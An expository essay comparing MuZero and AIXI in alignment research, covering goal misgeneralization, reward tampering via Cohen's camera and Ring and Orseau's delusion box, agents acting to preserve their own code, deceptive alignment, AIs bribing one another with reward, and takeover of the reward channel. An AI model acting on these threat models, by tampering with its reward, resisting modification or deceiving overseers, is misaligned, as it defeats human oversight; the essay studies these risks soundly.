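"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but a rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to a door or to a red object, and its training record doesn't show which.

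More informative training data may not determine which goal an agent learns. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the press. But an agent that maximizes presses and an agent that maximizes light would both press the button as often as they can, so training that evaluates their behavior would not distinguish them.

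Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the wrong objective might have an advantage because a proxy can save computation. Humans, for example, avoid pain without first working out how an injury would affect their chances of having children. Making that calculation every time would leave them less capacity for planning. The researchers also argue that more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so the simplest one that fits is probably wrong. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper uses its comparison with evolution only as an analogy.

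Greater skill can also expose a wrong objective that earlier mistakes concealed. The objective of one of the paper's cleaning robots is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well while it wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt, but stops cleaning once its world model improves. The weak robot's good behaviour depended on its error, so designers may not be able to predict what a stronger version of an agent would do by watching a weak one.

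Whether training produces a mesa-optimizer at all depends partly on how varied the task is. In a toy model, an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total of $P$ units of optimization to spend. Producing a network that can do $x$ units of search for itself costs $f(x)$, and the remainder goes into tuning behaviour for the $N$ instances separately. The best $x$ is

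$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. With 1,000 instances, an extra unit of search inside the network is worth having as long as it takes fewer than 1,000 units from training. Varied environments therefore favour networks that search. The model is heavily simplified, as the paper states, but it gives a reason to expect learned search to appear in general-purpose agents before narrow ones.

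### MuZero part by part

Cannell asked where a mesa-optimizer would come from in a system with a separate planner and utility function. For MuZero, Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning partly supports him. They point out that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi already contain an explicit optimizer, a tree search written by programmers and guided by learned heuristics. They suggest that supplying the search by hand reduces the benefit of learning another one. MuZero's search also can't have an objective of its own, because its code ranks actions only by predicted returns, the policy prior and visit counts.

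However, MuZero's search needs an objective, and its networks learn the reward and value estimates that serve as one. Any difference between that objective and the training reward has to come from those estimates. This makes the commenter's question about where a trained system's goals are located easier to answer for MuZero than for most networks.

The dynamics network learns to predict the rewards that the environment gives. Hubinger and colleagues regard this direct training as an improvement because it penalizes a wrong prediction even when the prediction would have led to good behaviour, but they add that the learned objective is still underdetermined outside the training conditions. In the maze with red doors, a network that predicts a reward of 1 for touching anything red makes no errors in training. In the new maze, the search would find a path to a red object, and more simulations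 would only make it do so more reliably. The search has no other source of information about reward, so it could not discover the mistake.

MuZero's representation and dynamics networks produce hidden states, which don't score anything themselves but limit what information its predictions of reward, value and policy can use. A hidden state only has to support those predictions, so it can omit a door's shape if colour was always sufficient during training. Search would not restore the missing information.

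*Values.* For board games, MuZero's developers leave out the reward term, so the search ranks moves by the value network alone. AlphaZero's simulator can recognize a finished game and supply the true result. MuZero's search never gets a true result, so during a game the goal of winning is represented only by a learned estimate of who will win. If the side that had captured more stones won nearly every training game of Go, the estimate might come to depend on captures. Self-play corrects much of this, because when MuZero captures stones and loses, the game goes into the replay buffer with a result of $-1$, and training on it lowers the estimate for similar positions. A proxy for winning is most likely to survive in positions that self-play seldom reaches.

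The policy network learns from the search's visit counts, not from rewards, so it inherits any errors in the reward and value predictions. The policy network matters most in Atari, where the trained system plays well even if it just follows the network's prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy has absorbed the benefits of search. It also means that a habit useful in training could control the agent's behaviour with little checking by the search.

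One of these networks could in principle also contain a search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer in the full sense. Hubinger and colleagues expect this more in recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, and MuZero's dynamics network is recurrent. MuZero played Go better than AlphaZero, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was because it stores intermediate computations in the search tree and builds on them each time it applies the dynamics network. This allows for learned computation that nobody designed, but it is not evidence of a second search, let alone one with a conflicting objective. A network that favoured losing positions, for instance, would have to assign them high values, and training would penalize it in game after game.

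The objection is therefore weak as a claim that a hidden agent might emerge inside MuZero. But even without a second optimizer, MuZero's learned objective may match the reward in training and differ elsewhere, and this version of the objection is much stronger.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the assumption that reward expresses a goal. In Turner's account, a reward changes the agent by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. His example is a human who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's routines for recognizing trash and putting it away. The robot may eventually learn that the button causes these changes, but Turner sees no reason why it would then try to seize the button, because its decisions have come from routines about trash and training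 has not strengthened any about the button. A robot intent on putting trash away would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes with reward. If an agent receives reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms whose main aim is to do so.

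Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to reach the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, stores a value for every state in a table and repeatedly passes each value back to neighbouring states, so a large reward in one state eventually affects decisions in all of them. Turner replies that the conditions of such proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. MuZero's score of 0 on Montezuma's Revenge is a harmless example, since a reward the agent never finds can't shape its networks. AIXI, by contrast, can plan for a reward it has never received if its hypotheses predict one.

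Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, but considers this irrelevant to alignment in practice. As far as he knows, AIXI is not the limit of any real intelligence trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the founders of AIXI Labs believe that it is. In 2023 he added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model. This excludes MuZero, which does plan with a model. But the original essay says he also considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, although the design would affect which goals an agent acquired.

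In a later discussion, a critic told Turner that AlphaZero is a clear counterexample. The critic argued that tree search optimizes the reward and the neural network is only a cache that saves computation. When Go and chess programs of this kind are ahead, they will give up territory or pieces to make victory safer, because only winning is rewarded. Turner replied that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward, as in AIXI. He said AlphaZero's search relies on a learned evaluator, which may respond to something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces.

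The critic's strongest point is that a deep enough search replaces AlphaZero's estimates with true results. This doesn't apply to MuZero, whose search only replaces one prediction with another. However, the reward in Go is for winning, so the sacrifices show that these programs at least don't pursue territory or captured pieces instead of winning.

By the end of 2025, Turner thought it more likely than he had in 2022 that trained systems would pursue reward for its own sake. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen it. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a system spontaneously. This change matters little for MuZero, which learns a game from its own play and has no text to learn the concept from.

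### Why planners may need learned reward models

Cannell's recipe avoids a learned reward by counting diamond tools with a fixed function. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that this won't work for complex goals in the real world. He says an agent like AIXI needs a "utility oracle", a built-in function that gives a consistent value to any state of the world. He uses the example of an agent that maximizes paperclips to try to show how hard it would be to build such an oracle, though he doesn't claim to prove it impossible.

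If the utility function scores what the agent sees, the agent does best by staring at paperclips and loses points when it looks away to make more. A new camera could also distort the scores. If the function instead scores the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, paperclips that are out of sight still count. But the designers then have to know how the agent represents paperclips, and that representation may change as the agent learns. Millidge concludes that advanced planners will use a learned utility function $u_\theta(x)$, with parameters $\theta$ fitted to examples of states and their utilities.

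Go and chess are exceptions because their rules define victory. Even in these games, a program that can't search to the end has to judge unfinished positions, and Millidge notes that a learned estimate is not guaranteed to be as consistent as a true utility function.

Millidge warns that planning is especially likely to expose errors in a learned reward model. The planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and the easiest way to get a high prediction may be to find an odd situation in which the model is wrong, so the search can become an adversarial attack on the model. He expects this to produce incoherent behaviour rather than competent pursuit of an alien goal, which would limit how much an agent could achieve by such plans.

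He expects a learned reward model to generalize about as well as the world model if both use the same kind of network, and designers could correct the reward model with new examples after deployment. On this view, MuZero's successors might pursue a learned objective well enough to be useful, though they wouldn't inherit AIXI's exact pursuit of a fixed one.

### AIXI's own version of the problem

A reader of Millidge's argument objected that he had misdescribed AIXI, which has no utility function and has to learn what leads to reward. Wyeth uses this fact to answer a reader's complaint under *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* that AIXI does not account for inner alignment. The mechanism that generates AIXI's rewards is part of its environment, and AIXI can be wrong about it.

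The maze with red doors can illustrate such an error. Suppose one program gives a reward for reaching anything red, another gives a reward for reaching a door, and the first is 3 bits shorter. Both predict every reward in the old mazes. The first has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight of the second, so if no other programs matter, AIXI assigns it a probability of 8/9. In the new maze, where a red object and a blue door are equally close, AIXI goes to the red object, and an observer would see a capable agent pursuing the wrong thing.

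AIXI then receives a reward of 0, discards the first program and heads for doors. A copy of MuZero with the same mistake in its reward predictions would keep seeking red objects for as long as its parameters stayed fixed. Wyeth compares the effects of malign hypotheses to goal misgeneralization. These hypotheses would prevent this kind of correction by giving AIXI a reason not to try the action that would refute them.

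Wyeth grants that AIXI, unlike a trained network, is certain to maximize expected return, but adds that the distinction between goals and beliefs is fragile. It is hard to say whether a MuZero network that predicts reward for red objects has a false belief or a different goal, because the search uses its predictions the same way in either case. However, AIXI has no counterpart to MuZero's policy prior, so a habit the prior learns can't be explained as a mistaken belief about reward.

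### Wyeth's three routes

Wyeth thinks a trained system might stop pursuing reward in three ways, which apply to MuZero to different degrees. Rewards no longer update any finished copy of MuZero. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) makes the general point that, after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only optimizes its actions, whereas an agent that keeps learning, as people do, learns and acts at the same time. Continued rewards would allow corrections, but only after the agent had acted on its mistake.

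A change of aims through self-reflection is a much more remote possibility for MuZero. Wyeth imagines that a superintelligent system that no longer cared about reward might patiently keep earning it to avoid being changed, then act on its new aims at the first promising opportunity. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of strategy deceptive alignment. It would require a system to model its own training, and MuZero's inputs are board positions or video-game screens, from which it could learn little about that training.

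For MuZero, the most plausible of the three is a proxy that matches reward until conditions change. The red doors are a small example of this.

Wyeth doubts that reflection or a proxy would draw future systems away from reward, because he expects their training to be so varied. Turner's essay partly supports this argument. He writes that when tasks are as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens only its own skills. But he also argues that the same training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Variety therefore makes reward a more plausible goal for such an agent but does not rule out other goals.

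Wyeth says his remaining confusion about deployment and self-reflection seems to concern agents that are part of the world they reason about, and he isn't convinced there is a problem. But he lists approximate inner alignment to an explicit reward signal among the engineering breakthroughs, "or 'miracles'", that safety researchers should prepare to use. So he doesn't assume that current training methods already provide it.

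## The case that AIXI's own goal is unsafe

If training did produce an agent that pursued reward as faithfully as AIXI does, it might still do great harm. Designers choose a reward to stand for a task they care about, but an agent that maximizes the reward will abandon the task if it finds an easier way to increase the reward. Several AIXI researchers, including Hutter, argue that a very capable agent would find one. On this view, a planner that acts in the real world becomes more dangerous as it more closely resembles AIXI.

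### The number and the task

Cohen argues that designers need to do more than choose the reward carefully. He explains why with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. With this box, the designers no longer have to judge outcomes, but they still have to get the number into the agent. They point a camera at the box, run character-recognition software on the image and pass the result to the agent as its reward.

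Two explanations now fit everything the agent has experienced. In Cohen's *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera records. The two models predict the same reward until something comes between the box and the camera, such as a card with a 1 written on it. An agent that believes the distal model has to improve the world to get more reward, but one that believes the proximal model can just put the card in front of the camera.

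The designers can't get around this by telling the agent to improve the world. Cohen knows of no convincing way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions, though he doesn't think it impossible. Any information about the goal has to reach the agent through some physical process, which the agent may be able to disturb. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a better-written reward would solve the problem, when the reward in his example isn't badly written.

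### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyzes a formal version of the card in front of the camera. Its "delusion box" is a program that can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. The agent chooses this program as part of its action, and at the start the box lets everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

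The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, counts rewards between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects per step from honest work if there is one. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, even if the attempt earns nothing when no box exists. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes that it earns the maximum wherever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

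$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from the real task needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists before it switches. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the real task delays the switch, but any agent that expects less than perfect reward does not need to be certain.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the value of success halves with each step. If three observations are enough to show success and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. So replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent judges success by its observations. The prediction-seeking agent, which counts correct predictions, also uses the box, setting it to show a sequence that is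 easy to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid the delusion box, which lets an agent write its own observations. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit its history $h$, so it gains by ruling programs out. It can learn that the box exists by using it, but observations it wrote itself give it no information about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best suited to general AI. However, nothing in its utility concerns people, and it could do a lot of damage while investigating.

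In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes that these arguments by Ring and Orseau, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The arguments also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. Hibbard describes the box as a formal version of *wireheading*, a term that comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres.

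Ring and Orseau also show why an agent with a delusion box might act to preserve itself instead of sitting idle, useless but harmless. They put the agent's code inside the environment, where other things can change it. In their simplest case, the code is either the original, which sets the box to show a reward of 1, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so an agent that maximizes reward behaves like one whose only aim is to survive.

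They show this only for an agent that already knows its environment, and they argue more loosely that learning agents would end up the same way. The reinforcement-learning agent would also be good at surviving, because it only has to falsify its reward and can use the rest of its observations to watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate observations to use the box.

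### Intervening in the provision of reward

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne of Oxford argued more generally that an advanced agent would seize control of the process that supplies its reward if six assumptions held. Cohen went through the assumptions on the podcast Hear This Idea. He didn't discuss MuZero, but MuZero playing a board game meets almost none of them.

He first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a long series of video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points, test its guesses and use the remaining attempts on whatever worked. MuZero does not do this, because each copy learns only one game and, after training, receives no rewards to test a guess against.

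The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing when information is worth acquiring. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to lead to such agents, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since he has designed an exception. MuZero is another exception, because its search does not calculate how much it could learn.

The argument also assumes that the agent does not start out considering the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves the planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game and judges the result. A MuZero copy that has only ever received board positions has even less reason to represent the computer. But an agent that works among cameras and computers has to model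 them anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

Experiments must also be cheap. An invented example shows how this depends on the agent's prior and its horizon. Let honest work earn 0.8 per step. Covering the camera costs one step's reward if the distal model is right, and earns 1 per step from then on if the proximal model is right. With probability $p$ on the proximal model and $n$ steps left, the experiment changes the agent's expected return by

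$$0.2\,p\,n - 0.8\,(1-p),$$

which is positive when $n > 4(1-p)/p$. If the proximal model takes ten more bits to describe, AIXI's prior gives it 1/1024 of the distal model's weight, and the experiment pays off if more than 4,096 steps remain. With a thousand extra bits, as might be the case in chess, it would never pay off in practice. Nor would an agent with MuZero's Atari discount run the ten-bit experiment, since all its future steps together count as only about 333. In a board game, moreover, every experiment has to be a legal move. As Cohen says, it would be tricky to choose pawn moves that sent a message to the people watching.

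The last two assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably take over the world, and that an advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. MuZero beats people at Go, but Cohen means a contest over energy and other resources. A program that can only place stones on a board can't compete for those.

If all six assumptions hold, the agent runs the experiment and learns that its reward follows the camera. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Taping a card in front of the camera isn't enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off, or a comet might hit the equipment. If further defences raise the chance of perfect reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, the agent builds them, because its goal doesn't limit the resources it uses. According to the University of Oxford's *Future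 AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over, because visible tampering would only get them switched off. If he is right, a weaker version of an agent could behave well only because it had no better option.

Critics mostly dispute whether the agent would want the reward. In an online discussion with Cohen, one critic compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that the agent's deeper motives don't matter, because if it works out what counts as success from the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it will behave as his argument predicts. But another critic pointed out that someone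 who enjoys video games doesn't want to get a high score by cheating. Such a player learns from the score without treating a falsified score as success, so Cohen still has to show that training wouldn't produce such agents.

### An agent outside its environment

AIXI has another defect, which concerns what it can believe about itself. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei stands outside his environment, and they consider AIXI a good theoretical model of how he works. Emmy is part of her environment and is made of the same material as everything else in it. She has to reason about herself as well as the world. She also faces threats from within, because she might create powerful subsystems that don't share her goals while solving a problem. Any agent that people build will be in Emmy's position.

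AIXI chooses its actions through the maxima in Hutter's equation, which are outside all of the programs in its mixture. AIXI can consider a program in which its actions stop having any effect, or in which rewards stay at 0 after an accident. But it can't represent the accident as damage to the process that chooses its actions. None of its hypotheses can completely describe AIXI either, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

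This can lead AIXI to misjudge a plan. For example, suppose action X gives a reward of 1 but damages the agent's hardware so that the agent will choose "left" in the next cycle, while action Y gives 0.5 and does no damage. In the next cycle, left gives 0 and right gives 1. AIXI's equation assumes the agent will choose the best action later, so under a program with these rewards it values X at 2 and Y at 1.5. AIXI takes X and gets a total reward of 1. When Ring and Orseau put an agent's code inside its environment, they replace the later maximum with the action the code would actually choose. Such an agent would value X at 1 and Y at 1.5, so it would take Y.

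AIXI might learn to avoid X from milder accidents if a short program predicts low rewards after any blow to the machine, but it could not learn from a fatal accident. MuZero's model has the same limitation, because its dynamics network takes each action as given and contains no description of the computer that runs it. This does no harm in Go, because no move can damage the computer.

AIXI can tamper with its reward even though it cannot represent its own hardware. The camera, the software and the wire are part of the environment, so AIXI can form hypotheses about every stage up to its own input. It could therefore plan to seize the reward channel while misjudging what would happen if it damaged its own computer.

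### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, try to model the agent as part of its world in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, rather than just its environment, as AIXI's do. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions, and learns about itself along with everything else.

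One consequence is that the agent's own choices become evidence about other agents. For example, two identical copies of an AI might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. An embedded agent that expects its copy to choose as it does expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it thinks the other agent will match its choice with probability $s$, its expected payoff is $3s$ from cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $s$ is above 5/7.

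The agent's predictions are sure to converge on the truth if the real universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to satisfy because the universe may contain other agents that are just as complex and are predicting this one. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealized agents can satisfy it and predict one another consistently, while still considering every computable universe, if they use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

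This substantially answers the problem of self-representation, but only for ideal agents. The agents also still have an incentive to tamper, because they still maximize reward. The copies in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each gets more reward that way. Cooperation between AIs may not help people either. Cohen argues on Hear This Idea that designers couldn't rely on moderately advanced AIs to guard against a more advanced one, because the more advanced AI could offer them all maximal reward forever in exchange for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.

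### Conservative versions of AIXI

Cohen has worked on two designs that keep AIXI's style of reasoning but weaken its incentive or ability to take over. One, developed with Hutter, is a pessimistic agent. It considers the most plausible models that fit its experience and judges each course of action by the lowest reward any of them predicts. It then chooses the course with the highest worst-case reward.

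To see how the pessimistic agent differs from AIXI, suppose both consider three models with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.6 under the first two models and 0.5 under the third, while a drastic new action gives 1, 0.9 and 0. AIXI chooses the new action because its expected reward is 0.935, against 0.595 for the familiar one. The pessimistic agent looks only at the worst case, which is 0.5 for the familiar action and 0 for the new one, so it chooses the familiar action. If it ignored the least likely model, the worst cases would be 0.6 and 0.9, and it would choose the new action too.

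The design therefore depends on the agent considering enough models. Cohen argues that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will always have some model in which a radically new action, such as killing everyone, turns out badly for it. But a cautious agent may also reject useful new actions. Cohen described the agent as "very idealized" and said he was finding it tricky to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice.

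The other design, by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, limits how far ahead the agent plans. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and gives it rewards. It maximizes only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves, so it gains nothing from events outside after the door opens. If the seal is at risk, the episode ends early. The agent can still learn from all its previous episodes, because its planning horizon doesn't limit its memory.

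The three researchers prove that their agent comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor while relying on the mentor less and less. Under a further assumption, which they examined empirically, they show that it eventually learns not to seek power over the outside world, though it could hold mistaken beliefs before then. The room also has to be secure. Cohen warns that an agent that cares about the next hour might find it worthwhile to break the clock that ends the hour.

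Even if everything works, the agent can help the world only through what the operator understands and takes outside. It might also manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the agent would have no reason to influence what the operator did after leaving. He also argues that designers could keep adjusting the system until its answers were useful.

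Neither design supports the claim that a practical planner is safe because it resembles AIXI. The pessimistic agent replaces AIXI's average over hypotheses with a worst case, and the boxed agent needs a short horizon and a sealed room. A planner that approximated standard AIXI would have none of these protections. Cannell proposed scoring outcomes with a utility function instead of using received rewards, but this approach depends on designers being able to write a goal into a learned model.

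### Reward as a signal of what people want

The reader of AIXI Labs' announcement who doubted that real systems converge on AIXI also argued that the danger comes from how AIXI researchers frame the problem. Developers intend reward to signal what they want, but in AIXI's formalism it is only the quantity to maximize and need not indicate what anyone wants. The reader therefore found it unsurprising that ideal agents of this kind ignore what the signal is meant to convey. The magic box makes the signal perfectly accurate, but it doesn't answer this objection because the agent still treats the signal as the goal.

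The reader thought that useful AI has to solve something closer to an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine has to infer it from the person's behavior. This changes the incentive to tamper. Suppose an agent thinks a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If people who want tea ask for it 90 per cent of the time, and people who want coffee ask for tea 10 per cent of the time, a request for tea raises the probability that the person wants tea from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent instead plays itself a recording of the request, the probability stays at 0.5, because the agent would hear the same recording whichever drink the person wanted. The agent therefore gains nothing by forging the signal, much as the knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the delusion box.

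Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered assistance games, and argued that similar trouble arises because the agent's information about the person has to pass through its hardware. The reader was unconvinced, because people know that their eyes and ears come between them and the world, yet still learn what others want. The reader also thought it strange to combine a learner of unlimited ability with the crudest possible human signals, and saw no reason to rank the learner's hypotheses by analogy with AIXI, which was not designed to solve assistance games.

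This objection holds only if the agent treats people's words as evidence of what they want, and it could instead treat hearing the words as the goal. On Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a chatbot that learns to maximize how often people tell it "perfect, that's great", and so might interfere with what its microphone picks up. As long as people praise the chatbot only when it has helped them, its experience fits both the goal of helping them and the goal of hearing praise.

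The reader challenged AIXI Labs to describe a series of agents, each better at assistance games than the last, that suddenly produces one as indifferent to people's intentions as AIXI. AIXI Labs describes the central question as how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without corrupting the teaching process. The two therefore largely agree on what a useful agent has to do, but disagree on whether AIXI is a good model of the agents that will do it.

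## What has been proved about AIXI's performance

The arguments on every side so far rest on the assumption that AIXI is competent. Cannell assumed that AIXI would find the actions that best serve its goal, and Cohen's warning about the reward channel depends on the agent usually succeeding at what it attempts. AIXI by definition aims at the highest expected reward, but it does not in general obtain a high reward in the environment it actually inhabits. Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI, the ideal that AIXI formalizes, "theoretically well understood", but much of that understanding consists of results about what AIXI can't achieve.

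### Optimal by its own beliefs

Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $w_\nu$ be the prior weight of that environment. The value of the policy under AIXI's mixture $\xi$ is then a weighted average:

$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means only that it maximizes this average, whatever prior sets the weights. The true environment, $\mu$, contributes one term to the sum. If $\mu$ takes many bits to describe, its weight is tiny, and a policy can maximize the average while doing badly in $\mu$.

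Hutter (2002) proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayes-optimal policy, such as AIXI's, is always *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest possible average performance across environments, weighted by the prior. Since every environment has a positive weight, a policy that did better in one environment and no worse in the others would have a higher average, which is impossible.

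A Pareto optimal agent can still perform very poorly in any given environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads and would drive far better than AIXI. AIXI would not be a safe driver, but it would do better in environments unrelated to driving, so neither system dominates the other.

Hutter also proved a "balanced" version, in which the weighted gains of any rival policy can't exceed its weighted losses. This limits a rival's gains in simple environments but barely limits them in complex ones. If a rival loses 0.1 in just one environment and gains in another whose description is 10 bits longer, the theorem caps the gain at $0.1 \times 2^{10}$, or about 102, which has no effect because no gain can exceed 1.

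### Approaching the best possible policy

A more useful theorem would compare AIXI with the best policy for the environment it is in. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward approaches the best achievable average as its lifetime grows. His main result is that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

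One such class consists of *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter's example of a self-optimizing policy acts at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ cycles, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best policy according to those estimates. With a lifetime of a million cycles, the random phase takes about 10,000, or 1 per cent.

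For an agent that discounts future rewards, the result also requires the agent to look further ahead as it ages. With a discount of $1/k^2$ at step $k$, for example, an agent at step 1,000 gives half its weight to rewards more than about 1,000 steps away. MuZero's discount in Atari is fixed, so it doesn't look further ahead as it ages, and at some stage a long investigation stops being worth the reward given up for it.

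No policy is self-optimizing in AIXI's own class, which contains all computable environments. Consider two environments in this class. In one, choosing "left" on the first move brings a reward of 1 forever and "right" brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Because the first move can't be undone, no policy can be optimal in both.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares an agent's performance only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every such environment, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

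They proved that, for any computable discount, no deterministic policy can achieve the strong version. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run loses too much reward. Now change the environment so that, from that time on, a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so its experience is the same in both environments, but in the changed one its value is at least 0.25 below the best possible. With MuZero's Atari discount, a run of about 96 steps would be long enough.

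Some policies achieve the weak version under a geometric discount like MuZero's, but none of them is computable, and AIXI isn't one of them. Hutter had conjectured that it was, but Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) disproved this by showing, in essence, that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found that under the discount $1/(k(k+1))$, which gives more weight to the distant future and satisfies the condition in Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments, no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for computable environments in general.

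### Bad universal priors

The equation for AIXI does not specify which universal machine $U$ runs the programs. The choice matters little for a system that only predicts, since a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

A simplified version of their main construction has two hypotheses. An agent can stay where it is, which earns 0.1 per step, or leave, which in fact earns 1 per step. Its prior gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that leaving earns zero forever and 0.01 to the truth. The two options have expected rewards per step of

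$$0.1 \text{ for staying}, \qquad 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \text{ for leaving},$$

so the agent stays. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.1 for staying, so receiving it doesn't favour either of them. After a million steps the weights are still 0.99 and 0.01, and the agent has given up nine tenths of the reward it could have had.

Giving more weight to future rewards doesn't make the agent leave, because the loss it fears would last as long as the gain it hopes for. With MuZero's Atari discount, staying is worth about 33 and leaving about 3.3 in expectation, the same ratio as before. If the agent feared losing only one step's reward, it would try leaving whenever it had more than 11 steps left. But under this prior, leaving looks ruinous, and it is the only experiment that would be informative.

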